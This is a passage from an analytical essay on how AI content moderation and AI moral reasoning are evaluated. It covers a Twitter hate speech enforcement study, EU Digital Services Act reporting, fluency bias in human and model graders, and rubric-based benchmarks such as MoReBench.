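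Zhang and colleagues distinguish whether a model applies a criterion from whether anyone should apply it. Benchmark accuracy is evidence only about the first question, and their results suggest it can be poor evidence even for that. Someone who thinks the comment about cattle should be removed may be objecting to the policy, and making the model more accurate would not address that objection.

### What happened to hateful tweets

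Platforms often report how many posts they acted on. Twitter's last transparency report before its sale in October 2022 presented hate speech as one of the categories Twitter acted on most. Such counts don't show how much hate speech stayed up. To find out, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues looked for hateful tweets and then checked what had happened to them (*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, 2026).

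The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. For each of eight languages, they drew 30,000 original tweets at random and another 15,000 weighted toward tweets that already had likes, replies or shares. Similar samples from four countries brought the total to 540,000 tweets. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the eight languages, kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Each tweet was given the majority label, and the lead author checked every tweet that anyone had labelled hateful.

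Tonneau and colleagues found that about 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Five months later, only 20.4% of these had disappeared, including some that users had deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's doing, accounted for 8.6%. About 56% of scam tweets and 50% of tweets with adult content had disappeared. After adjusting for other features of the tweets and their authors, the researchers found that hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful disappeared no more often than tweets that only one had, so disagreement over borderline cases doesn't explain this result. Explicit calls for violence didn't disappear more often either, although the sample contained too few of them to reveal a small difference.

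Automatic removal would not have solved the problem, because no classifier the researchers tried, including Perspective API, caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many acceptable ones. The same was true of GPT-5.1, which received a definition of hate speech with each tweet. A common mistake was to flag abusive tweets that attacked no protected group, much like the comment about cattle.

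The classifiers' scores were more useful for deciding what people should read first than for deciding what to remove. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In 100,000 tweets with the average rate of hate speech, that group would be 3,200 tweets, about 145 of them hateful. Removing them all would take down more than 3,000 acceptable tweets. But human reviewers could find the 145 by reading 3,200 tweets instead of about 50,000 chosen at random. If three people read each tweet, each at 100 tweets an hour, the review would take 96 hours of work in total.

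Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of review, prioritizing tweets with high scores and early engagement. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, review would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue if three people reviewed each tweet, or 7,222 positions and 2.6% of revenue if one person did. For English alone, using three reviewers per tweet would cost about 1.3% of revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under British law. They conclude that persistent hate speech "reflects resource allocation, not technical limits".

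The study makes a strong case that Twitter could have done much more about hateful tweets, at least in English and German. How much engagement with those tweets it could have prevented is less certain. The simulation assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see, though the study's own annotators often disagreed about which tweets were hateful. It also ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes, then counts that same engagement as prevented, which probably overstates the benefit.

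Measuring success by engagement is also a moral choice. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, so leaving them up doesn't affect this measure. But a threat that nobody likes or shares can still reach the person it is aimed at. Having reviewers see 80% of all hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of revenue, about twice as much as preventing 80% of engagement with them. A platform that chooses the cheaper target gives less help to people who receive abuse that few others see.

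A reviewer who agrees that a post is hateful still has to decide what to do about it. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that platforms could show such posts to fewer people instead of removing them. A platform could also attach a warning. Demoting the Irish user's comment would keep many readers from seeing it and leave it available to anyone who looked for it, but the user might never know it had been demoted unless the platform told them. The platform's choice doesn't change the classifier's precision or recall.

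### Sending disputed posts to people

A platform can send reviewers the posts that seem most hateful, or the posts that people are most likely to disagree about. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to find the second kind by giving five copies of a language model different priorities: preventing harm, understanding context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression, and applying legal standards. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. Software then measured how similar the explanations were.

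Wawer and Chudziak were especially interested in posts where the copies gave similar explanations but reached different decisions. One post complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything. The copies' explanations all mentioned the degrading language and the political context. Those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove the post, while those focused on free expression and law voted to keep it. The split looks like a conflict of priorities, but Wawer and Chudziak point out that it might also come from uncertainty about who "these people" were.

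The method was tested on 1,000 posts from a dataset that keeps each annotator's rating, to see how well it could find the quarter that annotators disagreed about most. Its F1 score was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the best alternatives that also needed no training on human disagreement and 0.56 for a classifier with such training. Sending every post to a reviewer would score 0.40. The method's advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions, so it came from their different priorities and not just from asking five times.

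This is a useful improvement in predicting disagreement among annotators, but Wawer and Chudziak didn't test whether professional moderators make better decisions about the posts they receive this way. The method could also miss a mistake that all the copies share. If every copy had been told in February 2025 that "tugeges" was a banned slur, they might well have agreed to remove the Kenyan comment, and it would have looked like an easy case.

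### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, gives the Irish user some rights regardless of how accurate the platform's software is. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes the comment must send the user a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must name the rule, explain why the comment breaks it, give the facts it relied on, and say whether it used automated tools. Platforms also send these statements to a public database, which researchers can use to study moderation, as *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) describes.

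Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which may not be fully automated. The user can also go to an independent dispute settlement body. The Act doesn't let a platform skip these steps because its error rate is low, and the reasons for requiring a person to answer for a removal are separate from accuracy. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

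The Act also requires platforms to include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation in their regular reports, according to the European Commission, and the largest platforms must break these figures down by language. But Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that the Act doesn't define "accuracy" or specify which posts to measure it on or which answers to treat as correct. If accuracy means the share of all decisions that were right, software that never flagged anything would score about 99.7% on the tweets in the Twitter study.

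Wei and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall instead. Precision is easier to estimate, because a platform only has to recheck a sample of the posts it removed. To estimate recall, it has to look for violations among the posts it left up, where they can be rare. In the Twitter study, annotators found just 706 hateful tweets in random samples totaling 240,000 tweets across eight languages.

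### What the published figures measure

TikTok reported that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, in a post on its own site (TikTok (2025)).

*TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, on the trade site Mobile Marketing Reads, gave a lower figure for the second half of the year, when 97.6% of automated decisions in the EU proved accurate. The later report included comments for the first time, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the software got worse.

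TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in those six months, 93.8% of them automatically, so even an error rate of 2.4% means about 2.5 million wrong automatic removals. The 97.6% figure is a kind of precision, since it covers only items that TikTok acted on, and it doesn't measure how many violations stayed up. It also depends on how TikTok confirmed its decisions. Having people recheck a random sample would test the software's accuracy, but counting every removal that nobody successfully appealed as correct would overstate it.

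Social Media Today reported about 104 million removals by TikTok in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. That percentage measures how much of the work is automated, not how well the software does it.

Figures from appeals look much worse. The Commission has published EU-wide reversal rates. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers its work as an independent dispute settlement body, which includes complaints about posts left up as well as posts removed. Davies (2026) reported the body's hate speech results for Euronews. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives how many videos TikTok restored worldwide.

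| Figure | Share of what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% accurate (TikTok in the EU, second half of 2025) | Automated decisions to act on content | Violations left up |
| 4.8% reinstated (TikTok worldwide, last quarter of 2025) | All 175 million removed videos | Wrong removals that TikTok didn't correct |
| 30% reversed (platforms' own appeals in the EU) | 165 million decisions that users appealed | Decisions that nobody appealed |
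| 52% overturned (independent bodies in the EU, first half of 2025) | Closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | Disputes that never got that far |
| Platform wrong in 70% (Appeals Centre Europe, year to March 2026) | About 1,400 hate speech disputes it reviewed | Disputes it didn't review |

These figures are consistent because people are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is right about 98% of them. If users appeal 30% of the 20,000 wrongful removals and 1% of the 980,000 correct ones, the platform receives 6,000 justified appeals and 9,800 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 38% of the removals that were appealed. If users appeal only 10% of the wrongful removals, it reverses 17%, although its software has made the same number of mistakes. A platform could therefore lower its reversal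 rate by making appeals so tedious that people with good cases give up.

A reversal also means different things at different stages. A moderator who checks the Irish user's comment against the platform's policy can find that the software misread it. But if the policy does ban the comment, the moderator will uphold the removal even if the policy is bad, as happened in the Kenyan user's first appeal.

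### What only large numbers can show

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that regulators and critics pay too much attention to individual posts. Platforms make so many decisions that some will always be wrong, and an appeal usually corrects only one of them, for a user who knew how to file it. The choices that affect most users come earlier, when a platform writes its rules, buys its software and hires its staff. On this view, people who want better moderation should examine error rates and how the whole system works.

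The Twitter study supports this. Scams disappeared almost three times as often as hate speech. In the simulation, Twitter's reported staff made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Users could not have found these patterns from a failed report or a few bad decisions. Finding them took a large random sample, and a regulator could act on them without deciding whether any particular tweet was hateful.

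Such figures are only useful if outsiders can trust them. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and regards the DSA's mandatory independent audits as one of its most important innovations. Researchers can now also check the reports for discrepancies with the public database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that platforms published their first reports on a common template in early 2026, and that the template's categories match the database's. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) had already used this approach on Instagram, treating inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting.

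Two matching numbers can both be misleading, since a platform may count the same wrong removals the same way both times. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counting an automated system's decisions can never show how good they were, and that people have to evaluate them. An audit therefore needs people to judge a sample of posts, including posts the platform left up, and those people must be allowed to say when a rule is wrong as well as when the software misapplied it.

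Individual appeals can help auditors decide where to look. The Kenyan user's appeals led Meta to take "tugeges" off its slur list, but Meta would have to search its records to find out how many other people had comments removed or received strikes for using the same word.

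## How fluent wording affects the assessment of moral judgment

A language model can write a polished explanation for almost any decision, right or wrong, and a grader may reward the polish. Suppose Meta had sent the Kenyan user a clear and courteous paragraph explaining that the comment had to be removed because "tugeges" insults the intelligence of Kikuyu people and ethnic insults have helped fuel election violence. Many readers would have thought it a good explanation, although it leaves out how Kenyans were using the word in February 2025.

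More testing doesn't remove graders' bias towards fluent prose. Their careless mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of answers, but this bias always favours the more fluent writer, so more ratings only make an evaluator more confident that that writer has better moral judgment.

### How fluency gets into a score

Many evaluations ask people which of two answers they prefer. Developers use these preferences both to train models and to compare them, so a taste for polished text can affect a model's answers as well as its grades. Other evaluations use a language model as the grader because it is faster and cheaper than people. The grader has usually had similar training, so it may also favor polished text.

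Psychologists have long studied how fluent and confident wording affects people's trust. Quattrociocchi and colleagues review experiments in which people took a text's ease of reading as a sign of accuracy, even when the researchers had created that ease artificially. In a mock trial, jurors found confident witnesses more credible and expert. In a later experiment, people trusted a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one who described the same accident, and they discounted misplaced confidence only after some experience with it.

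These habits work fairly well for judging people, since someone who writes clearly about a hard moral problem has often thought about it. A language model writes fluently about nearly everything, so readers can infer much less from its fluency.

### Moral advice from models and from people

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults compared ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and an undergraduate in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a group of 68. Participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed.

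On average, participants chose GPT-4's passage as the more intelligent in about three more pairs than they chose the student's. GPT-4's lead was 2.4 pairs for rationality, 2.1 for agreement, 1.5 for trustworthiness and 1.2 for virtue, and the two did not differ in compassion. The lead could have been largest for intelligence and rationality because polished writing easily suggests both, but better arguments could also explain it.

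To limit the influence of style, Aharoni and colleagues told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters, corrected grammar and removed phrases such as "in my opinion". Its passages were still 25% longer on average, and when participants learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them picked it out more than half the time. About 70% mentioned word choice as a difference, and the same share mentioned length. In a pair of passages about a robbery, the student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". It is hard to say whether GPT-4 gave a better reason or the same reason in more learned words. Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content may be hard to separate, because people use word choice to work out what a message means. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral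 Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the perceived superiority to style.

Undergraduates are a weak comparison group, but professionals have not done much better. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) asked 404 people to compare ChatGPT's answers to readers' social dilemmas with the columnists' answers. Participants found ChatGPT's more balanced, complete and empathetic. Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, 900 evaluators rated the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's, and the researchers wrote that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

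Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of those columns may date from before GPT-4o's training ended, so the model could have learned from Appiah's own answers. They used 20 dilemmas that the Times published after GPT-4's release, and showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would copy his style. When raters didn't know the source, laypeople chose GPT-4's advice as more useful in 60% of comparisons, business students in 51%, and ethics experts (academics and clergy) in 56%. Only 11 experts made these comparisons, so the true rate for experts could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. When raters scored one piece of advice at a time, GPT-4 and Appiah did about equally well.

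GPT-4 kept its advantage among laypeople when it imitated its rival's style, which is the best evidence here that the advantage didn't come only from style. But imitating a style from one example doesn't make two texts equally fluent, and Meincke and colleagues say that their participants judged substance and delivery together.

In their main experiment, 642 people from an online panel saw the same dilemmas. Those who saw both pieces of advice without knowing the source preferred GPT-4's 53.7% of the time, and those who knew the source preferred it 46.8% of the time. The texts were identical, so the seven-point difference came from the label. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found a similar bias in *A moral Turing test*, in which 153 people read justifications by humans and by versions of GPT-3.5. Participants agreed less with judgments they believed came from AI, whoever had written them.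 Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns affected their guesses about the author but had no direct link to how much they agreed. Polished wording can therefore lower a text's ratings if it makes readers suspect a machine, so an evaluator can't assume that fluency always raises them.

A hospital or advice service needs to know whether people find its explanations clear and useful, and ratings are the obvious way to find out. Ratings are also evidence of good reasoning to the extent that the raters can recognise it. The experts in the study by Meincke and colleagues would probably have noticed a crude moral mistake. But a rater who doesn't know that "tugeges" had changed its meaning can't mark an explanation down for leaving out the change.

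A high rating for one answer doesn't show that the system would give the same answer if the question were worded differently. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports that ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Its arguments on both sides were well phrased. Newer models may be more consistent, but the experiment shows why a person who reads a single persuasive answer can't tell whether the same system would have defended the opposite view just as well.

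### When a model does the grading

Grading with software removes the reader's prejudice about the author, but it can still give higher scores to a certain kind of writing. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses to six moral dilemmas from 13 language models. Three other models graded the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages people reason from punishment and self-interest, at the middle ones from social expectations and rules, and at the highest from abstract principles such as rights and human dignity.

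| | Language models | Typical human figures |
|---|---|---|
| Stages 1–3 | 4% | about 30% |
| Stage 4 (law and social order) | 10% | about 50% |
| Stages 5–6 (abstract principles) | 86% | about 20% |

Even the smallest model scored mostly at stages 5 and 6, and asking models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Responses with denser meaning and more complex sentences tended to receive higher stages (correlations of 0.61 and 0.55, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A response's coherence didn't help predict its stage once the analysis included the other features.

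That pattern would be expected if the graders were rewarding impressive prose. However, weighing several principles may simply take longer and denser sentences than appealing to fear of punishment. The graders agreed closely, with average stages between 5.35 and 5.47, but three models with similar training could share the same bias. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers reward models for saying. No human graders checked the results.

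Some of Kasat and colleagues' other evidence is weaker than they suggest. The average stage hardly changed from one dilemma to another, which they take as a sign that models aren't responding to the problem. But a stage describes the kind of reason given, not the answer. A philosophy professor might appeal to principles in all six dilemmas and still say something different about each. They also report that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit a lower stage. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife, and people can defend either choice with reasons from any stage. A mismatch between a reason and a choice is a fault only if the reason counts against the choice, and a stage number can't show whether it does.

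The study is good evidence that a high moral stage assigned by a model grader shouldn't count as proof of moral maturity. It is still open whether the models were reasoning, and Kasat and colleagues accept that behaviour alone cannot settle this.

### Correcting for length and style

The simplest correction is to make the texts alike before anyone grades them, as Aharoni and colleagues tried to do with length and Meincke and colleagues with style. Evaluators can also leave the texts alone and adjust the scores afterwards. A common method assumes that the log-odds of a rater preferring answer A to answer B are

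(quality of A − quality of B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio, the chance that the rater prefers A divided by the chance that they prefer B. The number b measures how much raters favour length, and evaluators estimate it from many comparisons between answers of different lengths.

Suppose system A wins 64% of its comparisons with system B, and its answers are 200 words longer on average. A win rate of 64% corresponds to log-odds of about 0.58. If each extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log-odds, length accounts for 0.4, which is most of A's apparent lead. The remaining 0.18 corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

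The length correction can lower an answer's score too much. An explanation of the Kenyan removal that adds two sentences on how people used "tugeges" in 2025 is longer because it includes the most important fact, but the formula would attribute part of its advantage to length. The correction can also miss other effects of wording, since a confident tone or a vocabulary of rights and dignity may impress raters even when answers are equally long. Evaluators could measure these features and add them to the formula, but talk of rights is sometimes the substance of a moral argument. MoReBench, a benchmark that grades moral reasoning against lists of relevant points, also corrects for length, and this kind of correction treats a useful extra point like padding unless the grader can tell the two apart.

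A better test is to change the wording and the reasons separately. Researchers could write one explanation that includes the decisive fact and one that omits it, then produce a plain and a polished version of each. Suppose the average ratings out of 7 were as follows:

| | Plain wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the decisive fact | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Omits it | 4.0 | 5.1 |

Polishing would add 0.9 or 1.1 points, while including the fact would add only 0.6 or 0.4. The polished explanation that omits the fact would score higher than the plain one that includes it, so an evaluator should not use these ratings to compare moral reasoning. With other numbers, the same test could support the raters' judgments. The hard part of the test is polishing a text without changing its reasons, and someone who understands the moral question has to check that the reasons have stayed the same.

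### Matching experts by other criteria

A system's answers can also match those of experts even though it relies on different evidence. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six language models to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess sites on matters such as factual accuracy, corrections and disclosure of ownership. The models correctly identified 85 to 97% of the sites NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites, and two of the six wrongly labeled about a third of these unreliable.

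Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.86 with the homepage text and 0.78 with only the web address, so most of its success didn't require reading the page. The score is therefore poor evidence of how well the model evaluates an unfamiliar site. Classifying a site without reading it needn't be a flaw, since a media scholar could also classify many outlets by name.

The models also wrongly called reliable right-leaning outlets unreliable more often than reliable outlets of the centre or left. Loru and colleagues think the training data link some right-wing language with misinformation, so the models treat that language as a warning sign. If they are right, the models agree with the experts when unreliable outlets use this language, but make mistakes when reliable outlets use it or unreliable ones don't. An overall accuracy figure would hide these mistakes, which would be unfair to a newspaper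 that lost readers because of its vocabulary.

Loru and colleagues also compared a model with people who followed the same steps. Fifty Italian volunteers with no training in assessing news sites chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at each site's homepage and up to two articles, and then gave a verdict. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same for 27 Italian sites. Quattrociocchi's Scientific American article, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, mentions 50 people and six models, but in the published paper only Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the volunteers' procedure.

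Factual accuracy was the top criterion for both the model and the volunteers. The model also gave high weight to whether a site discloses its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The model identified all the unreliable sites but also rejected 77% of those that the volunteers considered reliable.

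In this comparison, people relied on style more than the model did. That doesn't fit well with the idea that people evaluate content while models respond to surface features. Loru and colleagues write that people who ranked accuracy first were probably reasoning about content, whereas the model's identical choice came from learned associations between words. They may be right, but the experiment didn't test what produced either choice. With one model, 27 sites and untrained volunteers, it can't support a general conclusion about human and machine judgment. It does give a reason not to use untrained readers as the only check on a fluent explanation.

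### Whether plausibility replaces evaluation

Loru and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text takes the place of checking. Quattrociocchi and colleagues turn this into a broader thesis. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far.
2. This process separates likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones.
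3. The model therefore doesn't reason, has no causal model of the world and can't monitor its own uncertainty.
4. So its answer doesn't result from evaluation, even when it is correct.
5. A reader who accepts the answer because it sounds right hasn't evaluated it either.

On this view, greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because it gives people less reason to check. Quattrociocchi's popular article compares a language model to a doctor who has never examined a body but has read millions of patient reports and knows how a diagnosis usually sounds.

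The fact that a language model produces likely continuations doesn't show that it lacks reasoning. The most likely next line of a correct proof is often the line that makes the proof work, and finding it may require working out what is true. One could also describe a person's typing as a series of next-word choices, but that wouldn't show whether the person was thinking. Developers also now train models partly by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as a program that runs correctly, so resemblance to human writing is no longer the only target.

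Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against the thesis. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and the proof-checking software Lean verified many of the proofs line by line. Lean only checks proofs that have already been written out, so even if Quattrociocchi and colleagues credit it with the evaluating, it did not find these proofs. The AI systems could not have copied them either, because no existing text contained them. The process that found them therefore does not "lack any genuine reasoning" in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

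Models can monitor their own uncertainty to some extent. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about people. The model declined by default, but a familiar name suppressed that default. When the researchers artificially triggered this effect for an unknown name, the model invented facts about the person. The mechanism is crude and sometimes fails, but it tracks whether the model has relevant information.

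Models can also withhold an answer. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The newer model declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older one declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The older model still scored slightly higher on accuracy, at 24% against 22%, because accuracy counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer. Models' apparent inability to suspend judgment may therefore come partly from the way developers score them.

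The evidence on causal reasoning is more mixed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. This suggests that the models relied partly on familiar patterns, but it doesn't show that they had no causal understanding.

None of this shows that models reason well about ethics. Developers can reward a model for a proof that Lean accepts, but they have no such checker for moral arguments. They often rely instead on approval from people or other models, who can mistake fluency for quality. A model could therefore be excellent at mathematics and still write moral explanations that mainly reflect what raters like to read. The thesis is most convincing in this narrower form, which depends on how people train and grade models rather than on a permanent limit of the technology.

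The point about readers also holds. A person can accept a correct answer without knowing why it is correct, whether it came from a model or from Appiah. This is often reasonable, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice, because the patient has independent evidence that doctors are reliable. Such evidence is harder to get in ethics, where people disagree about which past answers were right. Someone who acts on moral advice may also have to justify the action to the person it harmed, and can't do so by saying that the advice was well written. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that models have nothing at stake when they judge, but this is more relevant to who should be accountable than to what a score measures.

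Evaluators can test whether a model's explanations help readers judge for themselves. They could have the model defend both rightful and wrongful removals, as determined by careful review, and ask readers which ones to reverse. If readers do no better than they would without the explanations, high ratings for clarity and trustworthiness are not evidence that the explanations help. If the explanations make readers more likely to uphold wrongful removals, a platform that chooses its model by those ratings could end up with fewer successful appeals and more uncorrected mistakes.

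## Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

Suppose two systems review the same 100 comments containing "tugeges", and both agree with careful reviewers on every one. System C works out whom each comment mocks. System D removes comments from new accounts, because it learned from its training data that demeaning comments mostly come from them. That pattern happens to hold in this sample, but D will go wrong as soon as someone with an old account demeans Kikuyu voters or someone with a new account makes an ordinary political joke.

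Both systems show good moral performance on this test, meaning they produce morally appropriate outputs. Only C shows moral competence, which means producing such outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, make this distinction the basis of *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature. They start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it on a particular occasion, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Performance in language can mislead in both directions, since a tourist can recite a perfect sentence from a phrasebook and a native speaker can stumble when tired. A moral score could likewise overstate or understate a system's moral competence.

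The distinction matters in practice because no test covers every case a system will handle. UAB Reporter quotes Haas and colleagues as saying that proof of competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A hospital that wants help allocating organs needs to know how a system will treat patients unlike those in the test, and a record of correct verdicts is a poor guide to that if nobody knows what the verdicts depended on.

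Some people use "moral competence" in a more demanding sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The definition used here requires only that the output depend on the right considerations, so researchers can test for it without first settling whether a system cares about anyone.

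### Changing the case to see what changes the verdict

Published test cases often appear in models' training data, so a good answer to a familiar dilemma may only imitate moral reasoning. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They recommend writing new questions that will mislead a system that relies on resemblance to familiar cases. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, which a model might condemn just because it sounds like incest.

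Haas and colleagues also describe a problem of "moral multidimensionality", in which many considerations interact and their importance depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The researchers want testers to write questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, and see which replacements change the answer.

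Such a test needs both irrelevant changes and changes that should reverse the verdict. A system that removes every comment never changes its verdict, so it passes on all of the first kind and fails on all of the second. A system that tosses a coin passes about half of each. Changing only the age of the account would expose System D, because its verdict would change when it shouldn't.

Models have often changed their verdicts when only irrelevant details changed. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Zhu and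 Lazar report that Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. People's verdicts can also change with their mood, so a fair comparison would give people the same distractions. A benchmark that includes each question only once, in one format, can't detect this inconsistency in models or people.

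The last obstacle is pluralism, which the two accounts of the roadmap describe differently. UAB Reporter quotes the paper's claim that morality can "vary substantially across domains and cultures", and adds that Haas and colleagues may want a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* emphasizes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without applying any of them consistently. A system used in many countries may need to apply different standards, but the more easily it switches between them, the harder it is to tell whether it is responding to the place or to the phrasing of the question.

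Varying the details of a case still requires moral judgment, because someone has to decide which changes are relevant. Nobody will argue that the day of the week matters, but people disagree about whether it matters that the author of an ethnic insult belongs to the insulted group. A test built on one answer to that question would measure agreement with the tester. The method is therefore most convincing for changes that nearly everyone would classify the same way.

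### Noticing what matters

Before anyone can weigh the considerations in a case, they have to notice them. Philosophers call the ability to notice them moral sensitivity. Most benchmarks hardly test it, because the people who write the scenarios have already picked out what matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that writers do this by using loaded words such as "steal" or "save" and by leaving out irrelevant details such as the weather.

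One study compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with people on two sets of 12 scenarios. The first set came from published datasets. The second used unpublished stories, with morally loaded language removed and irrelevant details deliberately included. Each answer identified which features of the case mattered, how much and why, then gave a conclusion and listed any further information that would help. Nearly 600 raters in each experiment compared the answers in pairs without being told to look for a particular verdict.

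On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the human answers at anything, and four did better at identifying the morally important features. On the new scenarios, three of the six models did significantly worse than the laypeople at identifying these features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed most, as its estimated chance of beating the human answer on this question fell from about 53% to about 41%.

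Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", though a fall of 12 percentage points is moderate, and three models did about as well as the humans. The new scenarios also included irrelevant details, used plainer language, and were unfamiliar to the models, and any of these differences could explain the fall. The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best human answer for each scenario.

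Professional philosophers did no better than laypeople on any of the five questions, which is the most awkward result. Laypeople may be as good at this as philosophers, or the raters, who were also laypeople, may not have recognised expert work. In the published version, Kilov and colleagues report that an average of 72% of raters agreed on the better answer in the first experiment, which shows some consistency but not that the majority was right.

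### Grading an argument against a list

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for grading a piece of reasoning. It gives graders something more definite to look for than "the better answer" and leaves them less room to reward persuasive style. The largest project of this kind for moral reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act. Another expert reviewed each rubric.

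Each criterion has a weight from +3 for a point that a good answer must include to −3 for an error that makes an answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning. A language model then reads the answer and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion. Suppose an expert wrote four criteria for an explanation of the Kenyan removal:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the explanation do this? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
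| Considers how Kenyans were using the word in February 2025 | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Considers how the removal affects political debate | +2 | No | 0 |
| Mentions the history of election violence | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Claims that every use of the word is hate speech | −3 | No | 3 |

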